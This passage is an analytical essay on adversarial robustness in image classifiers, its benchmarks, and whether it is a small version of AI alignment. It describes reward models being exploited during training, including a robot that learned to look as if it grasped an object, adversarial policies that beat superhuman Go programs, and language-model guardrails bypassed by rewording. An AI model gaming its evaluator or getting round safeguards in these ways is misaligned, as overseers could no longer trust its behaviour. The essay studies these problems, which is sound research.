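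The third explanation fits the timing best. If the problem had only become harder or more expensive, gains should have shrunk and entries should have become less frequent, but entries on every track stopped at about the same time, and the RobustBench project slowed down too. Research has continued, including work by Habibi's and Yu's groups, and some recent defenses are ineligible for the leaderboard because they are random. Still, if many well-funded groups cared about these scores, one would probably have spent ten times as much on the known recipe by now and gained a few more points. Most likely, each point became more expensive to gain while fewer people saw a reason to try.

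## What a robust accuracy score measures

Whether raising robust accuracy further is worth the resources depends on what a high score implies about a model. The score covers one set of changes to one set of test images. Developers would like it to also indicate resistance to other attacks or human-like vision, among other things, and researchers have tested several of these inferences directly.

### Other norms, larger budgets and unseen attacks

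Robustness under one norm guarantees a minimum level of robustness under another, which can be calculated from geometry. Suppose a CIFAR-10 model withstands every ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255. It is then guaranteed to withstand ℓ2 changes only up to 8/255 (0.031), because an ℓ2 attacker can put the whole change into a single pixel value. That is about a sixteenth of RobustBench's ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Conversely, a model that withstands every ℓ2 change of up to 0.5 is guaranteed to withstand ℓ∞ changes only up to 2.3/255, because changing all 3,072 values by that amount uses the whole ℓ2 budget.

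Any protection beyond those limits depends on what the model happened to learn, and it is often weak. For example, Scionis and colleagues' ℓ2 attacks left one ℓ∞-trained ImageNet model with only 15.5% accuracy. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), an early version of ImageNet-UA, trained 48 models against eight kinds of attack. ℓ∞ training, the most popular defense, gave less protection against the full range of attacks than ℓ2 training, and training for both at once added little.

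Robustness can also fall sharply just outside the training budget. Mądry and colleagues found that an MNIST network trained at ε = 0.3 had very little robustness at 0.4. Results for a single budget would not reveal such a drop. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) found that 12 of 22 robustness papers from three leading conferences gave results for only one budget.

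The same MNIST defense had survived many attempts to break it within its ℓ∞ limit. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) attacked it without that limit. They changed only background pixels more than two pixels away from any bright part of the digit, so people could still read every digit. Accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack, with no access to the network's weights, drew a line across the digit at a random angle and needed a median of six tries to cause an error. These changes are much larger than the ℓ∞ limit allows, so a better score within that limit would probably not have prevented the errors.

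Results on ordinary image damage are more encouraging. Croce and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 models with higher robust accuracy also tended to do better on corrupted images, on a newly collected test set and on pictures from a different source. Better clean accuracy, which often rises along with robust accuracy, may explain part of this. The averages also hide failures on particular kinds of damage, such as the heavy fog described earlier.

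Some other useful properties, such as calibration, are worse in robust models. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. In tests by Croce and colleagues, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 21 percentage points for ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 models and 4 points for an ordinary one, mostly because the robust models were underconfident. Rescaling the logits removed much but not all of the difference. The ℓ∞-robust models were also worse at recognizing when a picture belonged to none of their classes.

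### Who would attack this way?

Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attackers would have to follow the benchmark's rules. They sorted attackers by the inputs each could submit and looked for a plausible example of each kind.

| What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given image with a change nobody can notice | No compelling example found |
| A given image with any change that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
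| Anything that looks or sounds genuine | Getting past guards and a face-recognition blacklist |
| Anything that carries a required payload | Spam and malware |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

An attacker might prefer a change that is hard to notice, but if no such change works, they can usually use a more visible one. People who watch a pirated boxing match, for example, don't mind if someone has cropped the picture or added a border. The ℓp norms also don't measure visibility well. Shifting a picture by one pixel is hard to notice, but for most pictures it is a large change under any ℓp norm.

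Papers on defenses often mentioned an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make a self-driving car crash. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that the attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car has to cope with a missing sign anyway.

In a "test set attack", the attacker submits ordinary pictures and waits for the classifier to make a mistake. Adversarial training often makes this easier. The leading robust CIFAR-10 model gets 6.32% of unaltered test images wrong, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary model, so the attack would succeed more than 12 times as often against the robust model. Adversarial training is not the only reason for this difference.

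Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, disagreed with part of this argument. He wrote that errors matter more to security if attackers can find them easily, repeat them reliably and use them against many models, and adversarial examples often meet all these conditions. He thought developers should weigh clean accuracy against robust accuracy according to how often they expect an attack. In an example from his earlier work, a robust model was the better choice only if attackers using the stated budget were present at least 7.1% of the time.

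The current CIFAR-10 figures give a similar answer. Suppose an attacker alters a share q of the images, and the best ordinary model gets all of those wrong, as undefended models usually do. The two models make equally many errors when

$$6.32(1-q) + 26.29q = 0.50(1-q) + 100q$$

which gives q ≈ 7.3%. If attacks are rarer than that and all errors are equally costly, the ordinary model is the better choice. A spam filter might face attacks far more often than that, while an app that identifies garden birds probably wouldn't.

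Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow, gave the main reply in 2019. They accepted that ℓp limits don't match real threats well and that a model can pass an ℓp test but fail against a realistic attacker. But they argued that a model that fails the test will almost certainly fail against such an attacker too, because the attacker can usually make small changes as well as large ones. Similarly, *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) argues that any reasonable definition of an imperceptible change should include small ℓ∞ changes. On this view, the benchmark is a minimal test that any more general solution must pass.

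The reply is convincing when attackers control the pixels, as they do when they upload a file. It is weaker for a camera in the street, because an attacker who repaints a sign can't precisely set each pixel value. It also doesn't show that passing the minimal test brings a general solution closer. Gilmer and colleagues noted that Goodfellow and his co-authors had meant the ℓp problem as a toy problem whose solution might carry over to others. The best methods trained directly on the benchmark's own measure, and their robustness didn't seem to carry over to other problems.

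Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, goes further, arguing that the limit on the size of changes has kept researchers working on the wrong kinds of model. He would also test models on visible changes, including rotation, blur and occlusion. This is an opinion piece, and he doesn't test whether these broader tests would lead to better models.

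### Gradients that look meaningful to people

Robustness is also valuable because it may make a classifier's vision more like a person's. Attacks on ordinary networks usually add what looks like noise, whereas attacks on robust ones often add visible features of another class. Tsipras and colleagues gradually turned CIFAR-10 pictures into pictures of other classes, with changes of up to 32/255, using a model that was robust only to very small changes.

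The earlier example with one strong feature and 3,000 weak ones suggests why. An ordinary classifier's gradient is spread over the weak features, which mean nothing to a person, while a robust classifier's gradient is concentrated mainly on the strong feature, which a person is more likely to recognize.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which images optimized to control a robust network's outputs or internal values had related effects on people's judgments or on activity in monkeys' visual cortex. In 2020, Tal Golan and colleagues generated images on which a robust and an ordinary classifier disagreed, and people tended to agree with the robust one. But when Golan's group did the same with two robust models, people often couldn't recognize the images.

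Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, looked at which images a network accepts as members of a class. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network was more than 90% confident that the image showed, say, a cat. After repeating this many times, they estimated in how many directions the resulting images varied, using the participation ratio

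$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where λ_j is the variance along each principal direction. If the images vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, d is 10.

The value of d was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, about 250 for the most robust networks, and about 10 for natural photographs of one class. A network with 43% robust accuracy still accepted images that looked like pure noise. A network with 71% robust accuracy produced a recognizable horse, dog and deer, but its images for most other classes were unrecognizable.

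This is good evidence that robust models still confidently accept images that people would reject, but the ratio of 250 to 10 probably exaggerates the gap. People also recognize cats in drawings and noisy pictures, so they would accept more than natural photographs. The search also began with noise, some of which may remain in the final images.

### When the correct label has changed

Robust accuracy rewards a model for keeping its answer throughout the perturbation budget, which is a mistake if a change within the budget alters what the picture shows. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied this opposite kind of error. If O(x) is the label that people give an image, an invariance-based adversarial example x* satisfies

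$$f(x^*) = f(x), \qquad O(x^*) \neq O(x), \qquad \|x^*-x\| \le \varepsilon$$

Researchers altered MNIST test digits to see whether people would read them as different digits. They matched each test digit with the most similar training digit of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and altered the test digit to look more like its match. Forty people then labeled the results, and a digit counted as changed if at least 70% of the people who saw it agreed on the same new digit. With a perturbation limit of ε = 0.3, 21 of 100 digits changed, and at 0.4, 37 did. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, and 88% of those changed at 0.4.

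One test used a model with a mathematical certificate that its accuracy was at least 87% under any change of up to 0.4. The model kept the original label on 96 of the 100 automatically altered digits, as expected from the certificate, but agreed with people on only 63%. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof was correct, but it depended on the false assumption that changes within the 0.4 limit never alter the right answer. A classifier that always agreed with people would have failed the benchmark on most of the hand-altered digits.

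Such a model can still do well on ordinary test images because a dataset may contain features that are both predictive and too robust. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 and remains useful under changes of up to 0.4, but a model that relies on it can mistake a thick 3 for an 8. Even models trained at budgets below 0.1 made more of these errors than an undefended network. Training on shifted and rotated digits reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

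A better choice of norm can't solve this completely. On ImageNet, an ℓ2 change of 19 was enough to replace a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size was imperceptible. An ideal distance measure would always place images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding one is as hard as classification, because anyone who had it could correctly label each new picture by copying the label of its nearest labelled example. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) also calls the ℓp threat model a natural starting point, but argues that using the same budget in every direction and for every image has fundamental limits.

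Label changes are less of a problem on CIFAR-10 at the standard budget of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that perturbations of 25/255, about three times that limit, can reliably fool people. But the estimated ceiling of about 90% on human accuracy suggests that some labels already change at 8/255, and raising the budget to make the benchmark harder would change more of them.

### Images on which robust models disagree

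Reznik and colleagues ran the most direct recent test of how well models agree with people. They chose four ImageNet models trained for ℓ∞ robustness at 4/255, with AutoAttack scores between 42.2% and 62.3%, and generated images that two of the models classified differently.

The pictures came from BigGAN, an image generator that turns a list of random numbers and a class code into a picture. For each pair of models, the researchers chose two classes, A and B, and searched for a picture x that minimized

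$$-\log f_1(A\mid x) - \log f_2(B\mid x)$$

Here f₁ and f₂ are the probabilities that the two models assign. The total is close to zero only if the first model is almost certain of A and the second is almost certain of B. The search needed no gradients, so gradient masking couldn't affect it. It tried a batch of candidates, shifted toward the better ones and repeated this for up to 500 rounds.

The researchers used eight classes, including lion, golden retriever, race car and garbage truck. This gave 56 ordered pairs for each of the six pairs of models. For each combination, the researchers kept the three most divisive pictures, or 1,008 in all. Sixty people then chose between the two labels and rated their confidence. Ten people judged each picture.

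| Prediction from | Pictures | Agreement with individual people |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four models | Built against that model | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| Each of the four models | Built against two of the others | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 other RobustBench models | All 1,008 | 67.3% on average |
| One other person | All 1,008 | 81.3% on average |
| Majority of the other people | Built against each of the four models | 85.0% to 86.8% |

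People's uncertainty doesn't explain the results near 50%. Even on pictures that all ten people labelled the same way, the four models' agreement with them ranged from 45.3% to 54.5%. When Reznik and colleagues also took into account how confident the models and people were, they found a weak positive relationship for two of the four models.

However, the choice of pictures explains part of the result. The two target models give opposite answers on every picture, so each person's choice agrees with exactly one of them, and the average agreement for a pair must be 50% whatever people answer. The experiment could still have shown that one model was much closer to people than the others. In a simulation where people shared one model's preferences, that model's agreement was between 85.5% and 87.9%. Real people sided with one model of a pair at most 57.9% of the time. None of the four models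 stood out, but the 50% figure doesn't estimate how often a robust model disagrees with people on ordinary photographs.

The 17 other models give a fairer comparison because the researchers didn't use them to make or choose the pictures. These models agreed with people 14 points less often than people agreed with each other. Even so, the pictures divided similar robust models, and nobody searched for pictures that would divide people in the same way. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that individual people might have comparable blind spots, which would be very hard to find.

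The study found no detectable increase in agreement with people among models with higher accuracy under PGD, although 17 models are too few to rule out a modest relationship. It included no ordinary classifiers, so it can't show whether adversarial training brought the models closer to people, as Golan's earlier results suggest. It does show that high robust accuracy does not ensure that a model classifies unfamiliar pictures as people do. This doesn't conflict with the models' benchmark scores, because the search went beyond small changes to test photographs, and adversarial training doesn't directly teach models how to classify images outside that range.

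The leading model's benchmark score means that, for 7,371 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, no attack tried so far has found a change of at most 8/255 that makes the model give a wrong label. Researchers can use that figure to compare models under the same rules or to reject a model that does badly. To claim that a model resists other attackers or labels images as people would, they have to test that separately.

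## Whether vision robustness is a small version of the alignment problem

Even if robust accuracy tells developers little about real attackers, work on it could still be useful practice for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people want. Stanislav Fort made this case in August 2024 in *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision* (2024), which he published alongside the defense that Zhang and colleagues later broke. His argument doesn't depend on that defense. It runs as follows:

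1. In both problems, developers try to give a machine a function that people carry in their heads but can't write down. In vision, the function assigns labels to pictures. In alignment, it covers values and preferences.
2. Training on examples produces very good agreement with people on average.
3. The machine still goes badly wrong on some inputs, which are almost impossible to find by chance but exist in huge numbers.
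4. Tests on a fixed set of inputs miss these failures, while an attacker who searches for them finds them easily.
5. Finding failures and training them away one at a time can't cover such a large space.
6. Vision is the more constrained problem and probably much easier.

Fort concludes that researchers have to solve adversarial examples on the way to alignment.

### Labels and values

Labels are much simpler than values, and people disagree far less about whether a picture shows a cat than about what is good. A classifier also only has to recognize things. It has no goals, so it can't fail the way an AI system could if it learned exactly what people want but still pursued something else. Fort's analogy therefore covers only part of alignment, which is whether the system has learned the right concept. That part still matters, because a system can't reliably aim at what people value if it has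 learned the wrong concept of it.

Generative models give some reason for optimism about learning such concepts from examples. Image generators include nostrils when they draw faces, and language models put English adjectives in the usual order, though nobody programmed these rules. This is relevant to an early worry in alignment that designers might leave out one essential value. A powerful system that valued pleasant experiences but had no equivalent of boredom might repeat its best experience forever. But generative models are producing typical examples, so their success doesn't show how a learned function will behave on unusual inputs that a search has picked out because the function scores them highly.

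The two problems also differ in how developers get the correct answers. Developers who use a vision benchmark assume that changing each pixel by at most 8/255 leaves the label the same, so they already know the right answer for every altered image. Adversarial training depends on this assumption. Developers can't make the same assumption about plans, because removing one step from a surgical procedure can turn a good plan into a fatal one. They could ask people to judge each altered plan, but this would be slow, and a plan designed to mislead might fool them.

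A skeptic could go further and doubt that the categories that matter have boundaries simple enough for any classifier to be robust. Whether a business plan will make money may depend on tiny details, so profitable and unprofitable plans may be finely mixed together. One reply is that every plan still has a true outcome, and the danger comes from a learned approximation that is accurate on ordinary plans but fails on plans built to exploit it. This describes the danger fairly, but if the categories are so finely mixed, no system can have the safe margin around each input that robust accuracy measures.

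### Why wrong classes might be close to every image

Fort's claim that errors are both rare and numerous fits the earlier results on random noise, which classifiers tolerate far better than adversarial changes. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues, a group that includes Fort, proposed a geometric explanation. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all images that the network confidently assigns to that class:

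$$\text{PM}_c = \{\,x\in[0,1]^D : p(c\mid x) > 0.9\,\}$$

Here D is the number of pixel values and p(c | x) is the probability that the network gives to class c. As described earlier, such a set has about 3,060 dimensions for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, while natural photographs of one class have about 10. Doubling the width of a set in every direction multiplies its volume by about a thousand in 10 dimensions and by about 10⁹²¹ in 3,060. Salvatore and colleagues therefore call the mismatch "exponential misalignment".

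To see why dimension affects distance, imagine a random spot in a room. It is usually closer to a large sheet hung across the room than to a wire stretched across it. The sheet extends in two of the room's three directions, so only the third adds to the distance. Salvatore and colleagues worked this out for a random image and an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) with d dimensions and a typical radius R:

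$$\text{average squared distance} \approx \frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{d/6} - R\right\}^2$$

The first term comes from the directions in which the ellipsoid doesn't extend. For CIFAR-10, this term is about 510 if d is 10 and 2 if d is 3,060. For comparison, the average squared distance between two random images is 512.

The second term applies when the ellipsoid extends in the right directions but not far enough. A tiny ball can have all 3,072 dimensions, but with R close to zero the formula gives a squared distance of 512, so a random image is as far from the ball as from another random image. A wrong class is therefore close to everything only if its set is large as well as high-dimensional. Salvatore and colleagues chose the ellipsoid's size to match their estimate for a real network. In their simulation, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low dimensions to about 50 for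 all 3,072, which is still a distance of about 7, or four times the ℓ2 length of the largest change allowed at 8/255. The simplified model explains why the distance shrinks, but not why it becomes small enough for the benchmark's attacks to succeed.

The pattern was stronger in real networks. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets, though nobody had trained them to reduce the dimension. The squared distance from random noise to the set ranged from about 600 for the lowest-dimensional sets to almost zero for the highest-dimensional. Searches that started from natural images gave slightly shorter distances. On ImageNet, the sets for an ordinary ResNet-50 had more than 130,000 dimensions out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural photographs of one class.

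The strangest result came from CLIP, which matches pictures with text. The set of images that it strongly matched to "a photo of a bedroom" had more than 135,000 dimensions, and so did the set for a string of meaningless letters. But Salvatore and colleagues required a similarity score of 0.6, and ordinary photographs typically score only about 0.3 for a simple description of what they show, so the CLIP sets exclude most of them. Similarly, robust CIFAR-10 networks are usually only 60% to 70% confident on test images that they classify correctly, well below the 90% threshold. The measurements therefore describe extreme images found by search better than they describe how a network handles ordinary pictures.

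The study also doesn't show that high dimension causes adversarial examples. Adversarial training might lower the dimension and improve robustness through separate mechanisms. A better test would be to train a network specifically for low dimension and see whether it withstands an adaptive attack.

Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples a "warmup problem" for alignment because both problems require good behavior over far more inputs than anyone could check. They expect alignment to be even harder, since an aligned system has to act well on those inputs, not just label them correctly.

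### Milder readings of adversarial examples

On this account, adversarial examples show that a network has learned the wrong concept. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues gave an explanation that faults the network less. They altered pictures to fool a network and labeled each one with the network's wrong answer. A picture of a bird altered to register as a bicycle, for example, was labeled "bicycle". A new network trained only on these pictures did well on unaltered test pictures, including real bicycles. The alterations must have contained patterns that help to identify bicycles, even though people don't notice them. The first network had learned to use such patterns because they were useful, and its training didn't require it to rely on the same evidence as people. Different networks may learn the same patterns, which would also explain why they often make the same mistakes.

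Salvatore and colleagues object that accepting such features means giving up on making machine vision work like human vision. They add that robust networks shrink the whole set of accepted images instead of just ignoring particular features. The second point is not decisive, because a network that ignored thousands of weak features might well accept images that vary in fewer directions. But the milder reading isn't very reassuring for alignment either, because a system that judged actions by accurate statistical signs of human approval could still go wrong if a search found actions that had those signs but no other merit.

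An experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues is harder to explain with useful hidden features. They trained a network to distinguish points on two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, in a high-dimensional space. After a million training examples, it made no errors on 10 million random test points. Yet its boundary between the spheres was wrong along most axes, so points it would misclassify still existed. The network was almost perfect on average without learning the simple rule, which is the kind of failure Fort describes.

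More hopeful evidence comes from Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo, who attacked adversarially trained classifiers with ℓ2 changes of up to 30. That is about five times the length of the largest change in RobustBench's ImageNet test, but much less than the typical distance of 130 between two ImageNet pictures. The altered pictures also changed the answers of people shown them for up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of the same size had no effect. Adversarial training had apparently made the networks sensitive to some of the same features as people. Better training might remove more of the differences, though Reznik and colleagues found that robust models still often disagree with people about unfamiliar pictures. The experiment also makes it harder to treat human vision as immune. Fort believes that no small change could make people mistake a cat for a rocket, even if an attacker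 could compute gradients through the brain.

### When training searches for the errors

Most people who use an AI system never try to break it, so it could have many failures and still be safe in ordinary use if they are too rare to encounter by chance. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, accepts part of this objection in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). It says that an aligned system wouldn't necessarily be dangerous just because attackers could exploit it, and that many errors would do little harm. In its example, a self-driving car gets a reward of 1 for reaching the destination and −10 for crashing, but mistakenly gets 3 for circling the block when someone has put certain stickers on the road signs. An attacker could waste the passengers' time but couldn't make the car earn a higher reward by crashing.

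FAR.AI is more worried about AI systems that help train or check other AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Developers then train the main system to produce answers that get high scores from the reward model. If some bad answers score higher than good ones, training pushes the main system toward the bad answers. The training process therefore searches for outputs that the reward model overrates, even if nobody intends this and the main system has no plan to deceive anyone.

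This search has no ε to keep the outputs close to ordinary ones. Reward models can give high scores to gibberish, so developers usually add a penalty that grows as the main system moves away from its original behavior. Training can also exploit human judges' mistakes. In one case, a robot learned to look as if it was grasping an object when it wasn't.

FAR.AI rated the risk for several ways of using a helper system. The ratings are subjective.

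| Role of the helper | Main system's ability to exploit it | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model that scores outputs | Medium | High | High |
| Overseer that helps people judge difficult tasks | Medium | High | High |
| Model that answers harder questions by consulting copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Source of behavior to imitate | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
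| Auditing tool | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The main system usually learns from the reward model's scores alone, so it is more like a black-box attacker than one running PGD. Developers can also correct the reward model as training continues. FAR.AI acknowledges this advantage, but people have to notice each exploit in time and not be fooled by it themselves. The argument answers the objection about ordinary use well wherever developers optimize hard against a learned judge, but it is much weaker for a system that mostly imitates people.

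### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

FAR.AI's main evidence that these errors will not disappear as AI systems become more capable comes from the board game Go, in which players place stones and capture groups by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues, several of whom worked at FAR.AI, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time.

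KataGo learned by playing against itself, and it can search ahead before each move. Wang and colleagues trained an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read the weights, and it had to make legal moves.

The first attacker was trained with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and trained a new attacker, which exploited a very different weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. This attacker was trained with less than 14% as much compute as KataGo and won more than 97% of games when KataGo used enough search to play at a superhuman level. It still won 72% when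 KataGo searched 10 million positions per move.

The attacker that beats KataGo is so bad at Go that amateurs can beat it. Human experts can also learn the ring trick and use it to beat several superhuman programs. KataGo was a hard target because it was far better than any person and had trained by playing against an opponent that was trying to win. But that opponent was always a copy of KataGo, with the same blind spot. The result shows that a program can be superhuman on average and still have a weakness that is easy to exploit repeatedly. It is weaker evidence about reward models, because the attacker faced a fixed copy of KataGo, while developers can update a reward model during training.

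In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defenses. In one, which KataGo's developer had started in December 2022, a small share of KataGo's practice games began from positions typical of the ring attack. The retrained program never lost to the original attacker. But after Tseng's group trained that attacker further, using 8% as much compute as the defense, the attacker won 92% of games with a slight variation on the same strategy.

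In the second defense, KataGo and an attacker trained against each other for nine rounds. The table gives the results of new attacks on both defenses. KataGo is already superhuman when it searches 64 positions per move.

| Defense | New attack | Attacker's win rate | Positions KataGo searched per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on attack positions, December 2023 version | KataGo gives away two stones | 91% | 512 |
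| Practice on attack positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Ring around a very small group | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Elongated ring | 81% | 512 |

The attacker that used the elongated ring needed less than 5% as much training compute as the program it beat. The third defense replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighborhoods, with a transformer. This version played at a professional level but also lost to ring attacks, so convolution can't be the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only against itself may not explore unusual positions.

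The defenses helped somewhat. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of games to the attacks it had trained against, and new attacks took more compute to succeed when KataGo searched further ahead. But it had to learn each variation of the ring almost separately, whereas people see them all as versions of the same trick and find them about equally easy to defend against.

### Patching failures one at a time

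The Go results support Fort's view that training away individual failures doesn't scale. He calls adversarial training a brute-force method that removes mistaken classifications one by one, and compares it to the guardrails on language models, which users routinely get around. Alignment researchers already disagreed in 2018 about how hard it is to make machine learning robust. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this as one of his two critical disagreements with Paul Christiano.

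This describes adversarial training on images less accurately. The resulting robustness extends to images outside the training set and to other attacks within the same budget. A method that only memorized individual failures couldn't have produced the rise in AutoAttack scores since 2017.

The difference is probably that the vision benchmark specifies exactly which attacks are allowed. Developers can train on changes of up to 8/255 and expect test attacks to stay within the same limit. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network lost most of its robustness when attacks went just beyond the limit used in training. Go has no such limit, and neither would an AI system's possible actions. Adversarial training works moderately well on images because of this limit, so its success there is weak evidence that it would work for alignment.

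### Would a solution carry over?

Fort is right that vision is the more constrained problem, but a solution might depend on those constraints. In text, every change is visible, and adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Stacking copies of a picture at several resolutions has no obvious equivalent for a list of goals. FAR.AI calls image classification a poor proxy for advanced AI and would rather see work on language models, game-playing programs and attacks that aren't limited to small changes.

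A more general discovery could carry over better. If Salvatore and colleagues are right about dimension, a method for training a network to accept only images that people would recognize might also suggest ways to make a reward model reject gibberish. They propose looking for a similar problem in language models, where huge numbers of meaningless word sequences probably lead to the same confidently predicted next word. Researchers don't yet know the extent of the problem or how to fix it, even for images.

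Even if vision robustness closely resembled the alignment problem, that wouldn't show that researchers have to solve it first. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* counts adversarial robustness as solved if attackers can't in practice cause a catastrophe, a much weaker requirement than withstanding every small change to an input. Even by that standard, it estimates only a 20% chance that anyone will solve the problem before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that someone will solve it afterward, and a 35% chance that no one ever will. It therefore recommends developing alignment methods that tolerate vulnerable components, much as a secure computer limits the damage that one faulty program can do.

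For example, developers could keep auditing tools out of training, so that training never optimizes against them. They could use several independent checks and take a warning from any of them seriously. They could also periodically return the main system to an earlier version and retrain it with the latest overseer, which would only have to avoid being fooled repeatedly by the same exploit.

These measures reduce the need for robustness but don't remove it. Adversarial examples often transfer between models, so checks that look independent can fail together. A design that limits damage also still needs some trusted component that holds up under attack, so Fort could fairly say that alignment needs robustness somewhere. But that component would have to withstand a capable AI system that isn't restricted to small pixel changes, and nobody has yet shown that better scores on benchmarks with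 an 8/255 limit per pixel help developers build such a component.

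## Whether a well-defined benchmark makes a good target for safety work

Fort gives another reason to work on vision robustness, one that doesn't depend on how closely the problem resembles alignment. Vision robustness has well-established benchmarks, which he says makes it "a prime target for concerted safety efforts". Many safety problems have no agreed measure of success, so researchers can work on them for years without knowing whether they are getting closer to a solution. With a benchmark, they can see whether a new idea beats the old ones. Fort expected that a serious effort could make some progress fairly quickly.

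### How a shared task directs research

In a 2017 essay on the history of data science, the statistician Donoho credits much of machine learning's success to what the linguist Mark Liberman called the common task framework. It consists of a public set of labelled training examples, a group of competitors who try to predict the labels, and a referee that runs each competitor's program on hidden test examples and automatically reports a score.

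The common task framework grew out of a failure in machine translation. In the 1960s, J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs reviewed American research in the field and judged it prone to "glamor and deceit". Researchers admired theories of language that did little to improve translations. His verdict nearly ended the work in the United States for decades. A team at IBM later made progress using Canadian government documents in both English and French, and by the late 1980s DARPA, the US military's research agency, had adopted the common task as its method. A separate government institute kept the test data hidden and scored the entries, so a theory counted only if it improved translations.

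Liberman noticed that error rates in such contests fall by about the same percentage each year until they approach a floor that depends on the task and the quality of the data. Most progress comes from many small improvements, which researchers can recognize only because scores are comparable. People also find unexpected uses for the shared data.

Donoho claims that machine learning has succeeded in essentially the same fields that used the framework systematically. Some of this is probably a selection effect, because common tasks are easiest to set up for problems with clear answers, which may suit machine learning anyway. But the framework would also help, because competitors don't have to agree on a theory or persuade a judge, and many can work on the same problem at once. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), Donoho also credits shared code, because a newcomer can then rerun the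 best entry and try to improve it. He calls the combination of shared data, shared code and challenge problems "frictionless reproducibility".

Vision robustness seems to fit this description well, with its public datasets, standard test and shared library of models.

### A referee that can be wrong

The main difference is the referee. In machine translation or ordinary image classification, the referee compares a program's answers with the right ones, so a clearly higher score on hidden examples means a better program. In robustness, the referee is an attack that may fail to find the errors it is looking for. The score it gives is

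$$\text{measured robust accuracy} = \text{true robust accuracy} + m$$

where m is the share of test images that have an adversarial example the attack missed. The score goes up if the model becomes more robust, but it also goes up if the attack gets stuck more often. Nobody can tell the two apart from the score alone. For MeanSparse, which raised the leading model's AutoAttack score by 1.6 points, a better attack showed that m was at least 2.2 points. For Fort's own defense on CIFAR-10, it was at least 51.

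Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose a laboratory tries 50 ideas. One makes the model robust on 1% more of the images, and another makes the attack fail on 10% more, although the model is still vulnerable on them. A researcher who keeps the idea with the best score will publish the second one without intending to mislead anyone. Real robustness is hard to gain, and it is easy to accidentally create gradients that are useless to the attack, so testing against a fixed attack tends to favor the wrong ideas.

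The robustness benchmarks also lack a hidden test. The CIFAR-10 test images and the AutoAttack code are public, so developers can run the exact test as often as they like before submitting a model. Hiding the images would not help much, because the weakness is in the attack. Hiding the attack would make it harder to tune a defense to it, but outsiders could no longer check the scores, and a secret attack can also fail to find adversarial examples that exist.

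The best remedy is for people to design new attacks for each defense, but a common task gives them little reason to. Competitors in machine translation only had to improve their own systems, and the referee scored them. Testing a defense with new attacks means spending time lowering another group's score, and few people volunteer, as the maintainers of robust-ml found when they invited outside analyses.

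Progress has not followed Liberman's pattern closely either. On CIFAR-10, the leading model's error rate under attack fell by about 15% a year from 2017 to late 2020 and by about 6% a year from then until 2024. RobustBench has listed no improvement since. The estimated floor of about 10% doesn't explain the slowdown, because the part of the error above that floor also fell more slowly, by about 19% a year in the first period and 9% in the second.

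### Carlini's warning

Carlini drew a different lesson from the same benchmarks. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, his 2024 talk to alignment researchers, he introduced himself as a computer security person and presented his field's history as a cautionary tale. He thought his listeners faced a familiar problem. Developers can easily make a language model look aligned, but it may refuse a dangerous request and then answer the same request when it is reworded. Developers need a model that behaves well in the worst case, and researchers on adversarial examples had been trying to build one for ten years.

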